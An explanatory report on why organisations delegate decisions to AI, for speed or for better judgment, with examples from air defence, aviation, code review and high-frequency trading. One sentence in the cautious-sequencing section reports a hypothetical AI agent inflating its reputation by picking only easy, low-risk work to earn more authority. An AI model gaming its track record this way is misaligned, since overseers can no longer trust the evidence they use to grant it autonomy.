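# Speed-driven and judgment-driven pressure to delegate decisions to AI

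## What are the two pressures, and what do they push against?

Organisations hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) for two easily confused reasons. Sometimes a human would decide too late. At other times people have enough time, but the AI decides better than they do, or they believe it does. Competition strengthens both reasons, because an organisation that leaves decisions to people can fall behind one that delegates them to AI.

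The crew of an air-defence battery, such as the American Patriot, may have about a minute between the first radar track of an incoming missile and the last moment an interceptor can reach it. An officer who needs two minutes to make the right decision would be too late. By contrast, a manufacturing company's board with three months to decide whether to buy a competitor has enough time. If the directors lean on an AI system, it is because they expect it to value the competitor more accurately or notice something in the accounts that they would miss.

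The *response window* is the time between when a situation calls for a decision and when the decision stops being useful. *Speed-driven pressure* is pressure to delegate because a human decision would arrive too late to be worth much. *Judgment-driven pressure* is pressure to delegate because the AI is, or is thought to be, the better decider even when there is time for a human to decide. A board that overrates its software therefore faces the same pressure as a board that rates it correctly. Many decisions involve both kinds of pressure, and one can then split the gain from delegating into the part from deciding sooner and the part from deciding better.

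Either pressure becomes competitive when those who delegate gain at the expense of rivals who do not. A public archive that catalogues its letters by hand gives up some efficiency, but no other archive profits from its slowness. A trading firm that reacts late, however, trades at an old price with someone who already knows the new one. Similarly, a company that values acquisitions badly loses good targets to better-informed bidders and overpays for poor ones.

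Competition affects the two pressures differently, though. Where rivals set the pace, delegation leaves everyone less time to respond. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which algorithms shorten the expected turnaround time for decisions, and people then need more algorithms to keep up. A missile's flight time, however, stays the same no matter how many defenders automate. A rival's better judgment doesn't change the time available, but it raises the standard that a human decision has to meet. For example, the board still has its three months, but a valuation that would have won the auction ten years ago now loses it.

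People deferred to better judges long before computers existed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats delegating to more skilled or knowledgeable people as basic to how societies work. It treats AI as a new candidate for that role, now that AI can outperform people at various tasks. On that view, judgment-driven pressure needs no special explanation, because people already delegate to experts, as when they hand their tax returns to accountants.

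### Cautious sequencing

Both pressures push against *cautious sequencing*, which means delegating low-stakes, checkable and reversible decisions to AI first, and others only as evidence of its reliability builds up. Most people would find this policy sensible if they had no competitors.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines the criteria in nearly these terms. It calls the stakes "criticality", meaning how important a task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes wrong. Verifiability depends on how difficult it is to check the outcome and how many resources that takes; it is high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. Time is one of those resources, so verifiability here means how quickly and reliably one can tell whether a decision was good. Reversibility is the degree to which one can undo the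 effects, as one can after drafting an email but not after sending it.

Summarizing client meetings is a good task to delegate to AI early. Someone who was in the room can check the summary in a few minutes, and a mistake usually does little harm and can be fixed by correcting the file. Approving business loans should come much later. The bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it cannot simply take the money back. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, puts these two tasks in the same order, using a grid that sets consequence and reversibility against the strength of independent verification. Under this grid, AI can execute decisions automatically only if they are minor, reversible and easy to verify, and then only within limits and with a way to roll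 them back. High-consequence decisions still need human sign-off when verification is strong, but the AI may recommend or prepare the action. When verification is weak, the AI is limited mainly to finding material and supporting scenarios.

An AI agent needs a track record to move up the order. Tomašev and colleagues propose *graduated authority*, under which an agent with little history works under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a good reputation works with minimal intervention. The agent gets standing permission for routine tasks, but in fields such as healthcare or critical infrastructure it gets permission for one task at a time, with human approval where appropriate. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk work. The same problem can arise without a scheming agent, because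 an organisation that follows cautious sequencing deliberately collects its early evidence on easy decisions. A thousand accurate meeting summaries, for example, are weak evidence that an agent will make good decisions about loans.

In a second sense, reversibility means being able to undo the delegation itself, rather than the effects of a single decision. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, requires that a team be able to return a task to a human without friction or stigma. Its stated reason is that organisations under productivity pressure "ratchet delegation upward". This is a design principle, not a measured finding, but the worry is reasonable because cautious sequencing assumes that bad evidence can reduce delegation as easily as good evidence can increase it.

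A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Sisodia cites, gives some evidence of how closely organisations follow such an order. Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and full autonomy in only 2%. These figures are equally consistent with caution and with AI that was not yet good enough in 2024 to run alone, and AI has improved a great deal since. The percentages also give every use equal weight, whether the system sorts mail or trades.

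The two pressures matter because they push toward early delegation of decisions that would otherwise come late in the order, such as the interceptor and the acquisition. Firing an interceptor can kill people and can't be undone, so a cautious planner weighing stakes and reversibility would delegate it last, but the short time available to decide is a reason to delegate it first. For the acquisition, the pressure comes from the value of better judgment, which is greatest when the stakes are high. In strategy, though, nobody can tell for years whether such decisions were good, often leaving no timely way to check them. A board that waits for proof may wait through several rounds of acquisitions while its rivals go ahead.

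### Levels of automation

Delegation comes in degrees. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale in 1978, and *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The scale below is shortened from that version, with the now common "loop" labels added.

| Level | What the computer does | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
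| 1 | Nothing | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Out of the loop |
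| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Out of the loop |

The important boundaries lie between levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 5 has an *approval step*, meaning that the AI's proposed decision takes effect only if a human agrees to it. At level 6 the decision takes effect unless the human vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 the human learns of the decision after it takes effect. Writers use the loop terms differently, and some would still put a person "on the loop" at level 7 if that person could halt an action already under way.

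At level 6, a person has a limited time to veto the machine's action. If that time is too short to understand what the machine is about to do, the system is at level 7 in practice, whatever its manual states. But a system that gives people little time to act can still be lower on the scale. The collision-avoidance system in airliners tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and they should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki still places it at level 4 because the computer only suggests the manoeuvre, while the pilots fly the aircraft and may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. Five seconds is enough to follow a simple instruction, but hardly enough to work out an alternative.

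Inagaki also gives a case on the other side. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, pulled up immediately when the ground-proximity warning sounded. But they failed to retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically could have prevented the accident. The pilots reacted soon enough, but they did not have time to remember everything the reaction required.

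A single number can also fail to show which parts of a decision have been delegated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 to rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The company board could automate the first two almost completely and still vote on the purchase itself. Its formal procedure would look the same as before, but the directors would be relying on information that a machine had gathered and analysed.

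### Automation bias

An approval step protects people only if the person approving checks the machine's output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept that output without the checking it needs. People show this bias when they trust a machine more than its reliability and the stakes justify. Someone who only spot-checks a pocket calculator is not biased, because a calculator needs very little checking.

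Chin and colleagues connect the bias to judgment-driven uses in particular. They argue that strategic goals are very hard to falsify when they are set and for a long time afterwards, so a decision-maker who has used AI tools for long enough can gradually come to defer to them without being corrected. By contrast, a crew whose interceptor misses finds out within a minute.

Skill can also decay. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* describes a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. This differs from automation bias, since a doctor can become worse at spotting tumours without trusting the AI too much. But the two reinforce each other, because as people get less practice, their approval is worth less and deferring to the AI looks more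 reasonable.

### How the distinction arose

Early researchers on automation expected pressure to delegate decisions for speed, but not for judgment. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what humans and machines each did better, which Inagaki reproduces. On this list, machines were better at responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, computing, and doing many things at once. People were better at perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. An engineer who divided work by this list would give machines the tasks that had to be done fast and leave the judgment calls to people.

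The list referred explicitly to "present-day machines", so it made no claim about what machines could become. Later, Price (1985) and Sharit (1997) criticized it as too general and lacking numbers, and Sheridan objected that using it requires data about the particular context, which mostly do not exist. That objection still applies today to the question of whether an AI or a board is the better judge of an acquisition.

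Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, gave the classic warning about speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they might not understand it until long after it had finished its task. Because human action is so slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react to seeing it.

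Wiener also argued that preventing a disaster requires knowing when to use the off switch, as well as having one. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but send back no signals about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. His other example was a bottle factory that a programmer has set to maximum productivity. Its owner can go bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Six months is ample time to respond, so the problem in this case is verifiability rather than reaction time.

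Wiener also partly anticipated judgment-driven pressure. He observed that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that these qualities conflict. A clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. Wiener expected machines to approach the philosopher's position as they grew more capable, and cited draughts programs that could already beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. But he still thought the human brain was much the better instrument in "the higher areas of logic", and expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time, even as that level rose.

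The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. (His third form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller minds working together.) To illustrate speed, Bostrom imagines an emulated brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate. It reads a book in a few seconds, writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours (quoted in Milan 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the two advantages to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster or by baking a better cake.

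Quality may in principle reduce to speed, but this changes little for decisions in organisations. A contributor to the online discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* suggests that a supposedly deeper mind might only be a much quicker one, because a human with unlimited time and paper could carry out every step of any computation. No board has unlimited time, though. If the directors would need a thousand years of pencil work to match the AI's valuation, they are worse judges than the AI at the end of their three months. Another three months would not help them, whereas an extra minute might well help the battery crew.

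## How can one tell which pressure is at work?

An organisation that delegates a decision to AI may say it had to move fast, whether or not that was the real reason. To check, one can estimate how much it would lose by leaving the decision to people, and how much of that loss would come from delay.

### Splitting the gain from delegating

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let q be the quality of a decision, from 0 to 1, if it takes effect immediately. Let D(t) be the share of its value that remains after a delay t, so that D is 1 when waiting has cost nothing and 0 when the decision comes too late to matter. A decision of quality q that arrives after a delay t is then worth q × D(t). With A for the AI and H for the human, the gain from delegating is:

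gain = q_A D(t_A) − q_H D(t_H)

One can rewrite this as a sum of two parts:

gain = q_A [D(t_A) − D(t_H)] + (q_A − q_H) D(t_H)

The *speed term*, q_A [D(t_A) − D(t_H)], is what the organisation gains by getting the AI's decision at the AI's speed instead of a human's. The *judgment term*, (q_A − q_H) D(t_H), is what it would still gain if the AI took as long as a human.

Suppose that in the earlier air-defence example, the officer judges slightly better than the machine, but only one attack in ten leaves enough time for a human decision. Suppose also that the company board loses almost nothing by taking its three months, and that its AI estimates the value of companies somewhat more accurately than the directors do.

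| | Interception | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's decision, q_A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Quality of the human's decision, q_H | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Value left when the AI decides, D(t_A) | 1 | 1 |
| Value left when the human decides, D(t_H) | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Speed term | 0.810 | 0.014 |
| Judgment term | −0.005 | 0.098 |
| Total gain | 0.805 | 0.112 |

The officer's better judgment adds little, because few attacks leave time to use it. For the board, seven-eighths of the gain comes from better judgment.

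The model also gives the value lost by adding an approval step. If a human must approve the AI's proposal, takes the usual human time over it, and always agrees, the decision is worth q_A D(t_H), compared with q_A D(t_A) under full delegation. The two differ only in the speed term. For the battery, approval cuts the value from 0.90 to 0.09, slightly below the 0.095 the officer would achieve alone. For the board, it cuts the value from 0.70 to 0.686, still well above the 0.588 the directors would achieve alone. The board can therefore keep voting on every acquisition, and follow the AI every time, with almost no loss of value.

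A reviewer adds value only by catching mistakes. A board that catches some needs to raise the quality of the decision only from 0.70 to about 0.715 to make up for the delay. The battery's reviewer can't make up for it, because even an officer who corrected every error would end with a value of 0.10, against 0.90 for the machine alone.

### Where the model breaks down

The split depends on the order of subtraction. One could instead start with the human's decision, calculate the gain from making it sooner, and then replace the human's judgment with the AI's. The speed term becomes q_H [D(t_A) − D(t_H)] and the judgment term (q_A − q_H) D(t_A). This changes little in the two cases above, where the interception splits into 0.855 for speed and −0.050 for judgment, and the acquisition into 0.012 and 0.100. The order matters more when the AI is both much better and much quicker. If q_A is 0.9,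 q_H is 0.5, and the human's delay halves the value, the original order gives 0.45 for speed and 0.20 for judgment, while the reverse order gives 0.25 and 0.40. The 0.20 that moves between the terms is a gain that requires a decision both better and sooner, so it could reasonably be assigned to either term. This report uses the original order because its speed term equals the value lost to the approval step.

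A more serious difficulty is that q may be unknown. Delays are easy to measure, but a board may wait years to learn how good its acquisitions were. Suppose the board believes that its AI's q is 0.70 when it is really 0.55. The board expects to gain 0.112 by delegating but loses 0.038.

D can also change when rivals speed up. If other bidders start closing deals within a week, three months of deliberation might leave the board with half the value instead of 98% of it. The speed term then rises from 0.014 to 0.35 and the judgment term falls to 0.05, although neither the AI nor the directors have become better or worse at valuing companies.

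Finally, the model treats human quality and human delay as separate numbers, but people can trade one for the other. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had volunteers prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. Some saw an AI's recommendation before deciding, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure over-relied on the AI more, and answered faster, when its advice came first than under the other arrangements. People without time pressure showed no such difference. An earlier experiment with 159 people gave mixed results, partly because those who had worked against a timer kept their habits after it was gone. These puzzles are very different from air defence, but the result makes sense. A hurried officer can save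 time by trusting the screen, and q_H then drifts towards q_A.

### If everyone had to wait

A quicker test, which needs no numbers, is whether the organisation would still delegate if every competitor had to wait as long as a human needs. In the model, D(t_A) and D(t_H) are equal when waiting causes no loss to anyone. The speed term is then zero, so the gain is positive only if the AI is the better judge.

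If a trading firm uses an algorithm only to reach new prices first, market rules can remove its reason to delegate by making all orders wait. A board with three months to decide on a purchase would still want its AI's valuation, because without it, a rival with equally good software and the same three months would outbid the board for a good purchase or avoid a bad one.

The test needs more care with missiles, because their flight time doesn't depend on what other armies do. Applying it to the battery means imagining that the missile stops in mid-air while the officer thinks. With the numbers above, the army would prefer the officer in that case, so the pressure is speed-driven. But an agreement among defenders to go slowly would not relieve it.

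A short deadline isn't enough to make a case speed-driven, either. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) compares how much time different warnings leave for a response. The collision-avoidance system in airliners issues its advice 15 to 35 seconds before two aircraft would be closest to each other. A terrain caution comes 40 to 60 seconds before a possible impact, followed by a warning at 20 to 30 seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds ahead. So pilots usually have time to follow the advice, while a driver may not.

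But having time doesn't guarantee the right response. In July 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany, although both carried the collision-avoidance system. One crew descended as its system advised, but the other also descended, against its system's instruction to climb. Reacting faster in the same direction would not have saved them, so on the face of it an automatic manoeuvre would have helped by taking the second aircraft in the right direction, even though the whole episode took seconds.

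### An engine alarm during take-off

In real decisions, the pressure can change from one kind to the other partway through. Inagaki mathematically analysed one such decision, whether to abort a take-off when an engine alarm sounds. Under the standard rule, the pilot should abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. At or above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

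The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and begin to stop by pulling back the throttles.

The analysis rests on three assumptions. First, the sensor can raise a false alarm. Second, the pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre, a bird strike or an engine fire may produce symptoms much like those of a failed engine. Sometimes the pilot will hesitate to call the alarm true or false. Third, wrong and late decisions both do harm, and the amount of harm varies with the situation.

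Inagaki then compared the expected losses of different arrangements, given that the alarm has sounded. An expected loss is the cost of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, added up over all the mistakes. The comparison divides the take-off run into three zones:

- When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- When it is almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate, unable to tell whether the engine has failed.
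- In between, the right choice depends on the situation.

A simplified example, again with invented numbers, illustrates why the answer changes along the runway. Suppose one alarm in ten is false. A computer that aborts at every alarm below V1 is never late, but it aborts needlessly in that one case. A pilot recognises every false alarm but hesitates in a fifth of the real failures, or 18% of all alarms. Early in the run, plenty of runway is left, so suppose a needless abort does 10 units of harm and hesitation only 2. The computer's expected harm per alarm is then 1 and the pilot's is 0.36, so the pilot should decide. Near V1, hard braking is more dangerous and hesitation can send the aircraft off the end of the runway, so suppose the harms rise to 50 and 100 respectively. The computer's expected harm is then 5 and the pilot's is 18, so the computer should decide.

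In the terms of the earlier model, the pilot's judgment may be just as good at both points, but D(t_H), the value left by the time the pilot acts, has changed. Any fixed arrangement is wrong at one of these points. Full automation gives up the pilot's ability to reject a false alarm when there is time to do so, and permanent pilot authority results in late decisions when there isn't. Inagaki proved that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Authority should shift between the pilot and the automation as the situation changes.

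*Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) had already proved a similar result in a more general setting, where people supervise large computer-controlled systems and may distrust the warnings or misunderstand what is happening. It showed that responsibility should shift with the situation, contrary to the usual design principle that a human must always be in control.

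In practice, the zones can fall at different speeds for different aircraft, and a sensor with fewer false alarms would strengthen the case for the computer. But the proof rules out the common argument that because a single moment is urgent, the machine should have the decision throughout.

### Would a better display be enough?

An alternative to taking authority away from the pilot is to help the pilot decide faster. The cockpit displays that Inagaki discusses show the message "Engine failure", which means stop before V1 and go after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki proved that if pilots are to keep authority at all times, the display must support the decision directly, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort".

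Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested this idea in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* and found that the direct message worked better than the conventional caution. They also pointed out a weakness they called time-fragility. "Abort" can be good advice one moment and bad advice very soon afterwards, and they argued that this may affect pilots' trust in the system and confidence in themselves. They proposed a display that shows how briefly the advice stays valid.

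Even so, Inagaki reports that in experiments run with the same colleagues, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer. Clearer advice leaves the pilot less to interpret, but the pilot must still notice it, accept it and move the throttles.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, describe the same difficulty in cars. When a computer detects that the car ahead is braking hard and the driver hasn't reacted, it can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Braking prevents the accident if the computer has judged both the traffic and the driver correctly, while a warning also requires the driver to respond properly. For instance, if the computer recognises the danger 95% of the time and the driver's inaction 99% of the time, automatic braking works in about 94% of cases. If 70%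 of drivers respond properly to a warning, the warning works in only about 66%.

In this model, false alarms are equally likely whether the computer brakes automatically or only warns the driver. A needless warning is mostly an annoyance, but needless braking may cause a crash from behind. The computer could reduce false alarms by collecting more information first, but the delay is a particular problem for the warning because it leaves the driver less time to react.

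In both analyses, the computer can be the right one to act even if its judgment is no better than the person's and it may misread the situation, provided that the person would often respond too late or not at all.

### Too many decisions

Organisations also run short of time when they have too many decisions to make, even if each one could wait. People often describe this as a need for speed, but the cause is volume. A clerk who can process 50 forms a day and receives 150 will fall behind even if no form is urgent.

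Which pressure is at work can affect how much automation is best. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube at a nuclear power plant. The procedure finished soonest on average when the operator had a limited time to veto each action. The operator's mental load was lowest when the computer acted first and reported afterward. A designer who wanted speed would thus have chosen a different level of automation from one who wanted to relieve an overloaded operator.

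The best evidence on volume comes from software. Programmers submit changes to shared code as *pull requests*, which colleagues traditionally review before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company reached it in the tenth month.

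Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests whose review included at least one written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Later in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

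Humans lost oversight here even though the response window was not short. Pull requests can wait, and a competent reviewer could have examined any one of them. More reviewers or fewer pull requests would have eased the problem, whereas adding a second officer does not allow more time before a missile arrives.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But both measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so they don't establish that the lost human review was unnecessary. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller effects.

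Open-source projects provide partial evidence of which pressure is at work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in public AI research and development code. Pull requests with traces of AI authorship were typically less likely to receive a formal human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. This is roughly what one would expect if the volume of pull requests reduces review more than AI authorship itself does.

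Using AI to review the extra code may not solve the problem. Interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggested that a growing volume of pull requests leads people to adopt AI for review, but the survey results did not support the idea that this removes the difficulty. Those results were correlations, so the backlog might have been worse without AI review.

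Volume can eventually turn into speed pressure, because a human's delay includes the time a decision spends in the queue. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. If a rival ships its product during that wait, the company has begun to lose value because of the backlog, as it would from a slow decision.

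### Cheaper decisions

Cost is another reason to delegate, and it can favour an AI that is neither quicker nor better. Inagaki's list of the traditional ways engineers divide work includes one rule that gives each task to the person or machine that does it better, and a separate rule that gives it to whichever does it more cheaply. Under the second rule, a task stays with a person if automating it would cost more than hiring someone.

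The model can include cost by adding the human's cost minus the AI's cost to the gain from delegating. Suppose an insurer's AI handles small claims at a quality of 0.80, a human handles them at 0.85, and nobody minds waiting a day. The judgment term is −0.05 and the speed term is zero. But if the human's work costs 0.10 on the same scale and the AI's costs 0.01, the insurer saves 0.09 and still gains 0.04 by delegating.

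Delegation doesn't always make each item cheaper, though. At the software company, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times, so tool spending per pull request grew more than tenfold. This excludes the cost of developers' time, so the total cost per pull request may have followed a different trend.

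The waiting test alone can't distinguish judgment-driven pressure from pressure to handle volume or cut costs, because an overloaded or thrifty organisation would still delegate if everybody had to wait. It also helps to ask whether the organisation would still delegate if it could find enough equally skilled people at today's pay, and whether it would do so if those people worked for free.

| Main reason | Still delegate if everyone had to wait? | If enough people were available at today's pay? | If they worked for free? |
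|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judgment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volume | Yes | No | No |
| Cost | Yes | Yes | No |

The software company's move to automated review fits the volume row best, though not perfectly. Automated review overtook human review within months of the June 2025 target, but output per developer did not approach double its old level until April 2026, so the move came before the heaviest load. Low cost or confidence in the automated reviewers may explain the early move, but one can't determine which from the review figures alone.

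## Why can no human approve each high-frequency trade?

In high-frequency trading, computers send and cancel buy and sell orders within fractions of a second. Some of this trading is a race that ends thousands of times sooner than a person can react, which makes high-frequency trading the clearest case of speed-driven pressure.

### One race, step by step

A stock exchange's computer keeps a list of the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell each stock. Many of these offers, or *quotes*, come from firms called *market makers*. They offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the *spread*, the small gap between the two prices. The computer handles incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

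Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, give an example from August 9, 2011. It involves two investments that both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund that trades in New York. Over a minute or more their prices move almost identically, but that afternoon the futures price jumped and for a moment the fund's price stayed where it was. A race of this kind runs as follows:

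1. The price jumps in Chicago.
2. Quotes in New York are now out of date, so anyone who can still buy the fund at the old price will probably make a profit.
3. Some firms send orders to buy at the old price, which traders call *sniping*.
4. The market makers who posted the old quotes send messages to cancel them.
5. The exchange acts on whichever message reaches it first. If that is a buy order, the sniper gets a bargain at the market maker's expense. If it is a cancellation, the snipers get nothing from that quote.

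Economists call this *latency arbitrage*: latency is delay, and arbitrage is profiting from a price gap between things that are worth the same.

The decision to trade takes almost no judgment. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, define latency arbitrage as an opportunity so "mechanical and obvious" that capturing it is mainly a contest in speed. A human who saw the two prices would make the same choice as the computer, so nearly all the gain from delegating comes from speed. People use judgment beforehand, when they have days or months to choose which signals the program should react to and how much money it may risk.

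High-frequency trading programs don't need advanced AI to win. Some firms build the trading rule into hardware to save time, and a large language model would be far too slow to compete. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes agents built on such models as a third wave of automation, after electronic order books and high-frequency trading. These agents find, negotiate for and buy goods and services. A lead of a few microseconds matters little in a negotiation, so firms that adopt these agents have other reasons for delegating.

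### How fast and how common the races are

Ordinary market records show only the messages that changed the list of quotes, so they omit the failed attempts of traders who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority obtained under its legal powers. These records include failed attempts, such as orders to buy at a price that was no longer available and cancellations that came too late. They cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, for the large companies in the FTSE 350 index.

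An event counted as a race only if at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, with at least one success and one failure. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. Aquilina and colleagues set this limit by adding the exchange's processing time for the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest reaction they observed from any firm, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

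| What Aquilina and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common lead of the winner over the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Average lead | 79 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Share of races won and lost by the six most active firms | Over 80% of each |
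| Average profit per race | About £2 |

A blink lasts about 400 milliseconds, according to Budish and colleagues, long enough for about 5,000 races of average length to take place one after another. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on, more than 8,000 times as long as the fastest firm in the London data. Approving a trade would take much longer, because the approver would also have to read it and think about it.

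Even without the time limit, nobody would pay people to approve these trades. The London data contain about 71,000 races a day, or more than two a second while the exchange is open. If an approver cost £60 an hour and spent two minutes on each race, the wages would use up the whole £2 at stake in each one.

The small profits add up because there are so many races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. They extrapolated this from nine weeks on one exchange, so the figure is a rough order of magnitude, and it leaves out currencies, bonds and futures. The cost to an individual investor is only around 50 pence on a £10,000 trade.

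### Why no firm can slow down alone

A sniping firm that waits for human approval loses every race, and if a market maker waits for approval before cancelling its quotes, other firms snipe it every time. Budish and colleagues describe this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. All the firms would save money if none of them invested in speed. But one fast firm can take all the bargains if the others stay slow, and fast firms will snipe any firm that stays slow.

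Being as fast as everyone else isn't enough to protect a market maker. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) explains that when N equally fast firms react to the same news, one tries to cancel its outdated quote while the other N − 1 try to trade against it first. Chance decides whose message arrives first, so the market maker loses with probability (N − 1)/N. With six firms, it loses five races out of six on average.

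In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, for an estimated $300 million. It cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5 milliseconds. Budish and colleagues found that price gaps between the Chicago contract and the New York fund typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011. The firms' spending had shortened the time available to respond, but the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed.

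Slower firms can still take part in the market, but they lose money in races. In London, firms outside the top six posted 58% of the quotes, by value, that others took in races, but did only about 20% of the taking. Slower firms can cover these losses by charging wider spreads, which other investors pay. A pension fund can let its managers spend weeks deciding whether to buy a company's shares, and use a program only to place the orders.

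Budish and colleagues blame the races on the rules of continuous trading. Because the exchange processes messages one at a time and can distinguish those that arrive microseconds apart, one firm would always be first, even if every firm received the news at the same instant and had identical equipment. Faster technology therefore can't end the races, though changing the trading rules might.

### Trading in batches

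Budish, Cramton and Shim propose the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them all as simultaneous, and then carries out the trades at a single price. They suggested an interval of one second in their 2013 draft and a tenth of a second in the version published in 2015.

Suppose one firm reacts to news 5 microseconds sooner than another, and the exchange closes a batch every 100 milliseconds. If both messages arrive before the batch closes, the lead is worth nothing. It matters only if the batch closes in the 5 microseconds between the two messages. For news that comes at a random moment, the probability of this is the lead divided by the interval:

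5 microseconds / 100,000 microseconds = 0.00005, or 0.005%

That is one case in 20,000. Batching also changes what happens when several snipers go after the same quote. Suppose a market maker offers a share at £100 and news raises its value to £102. In continuous trading, the first sniper buys it for £100. In a batch auction, the snipers bid against each other until the price reaches nearly £102, so the market maker loses little. Usually the market maker will have cancelled the old quote before the batch closes anyway.

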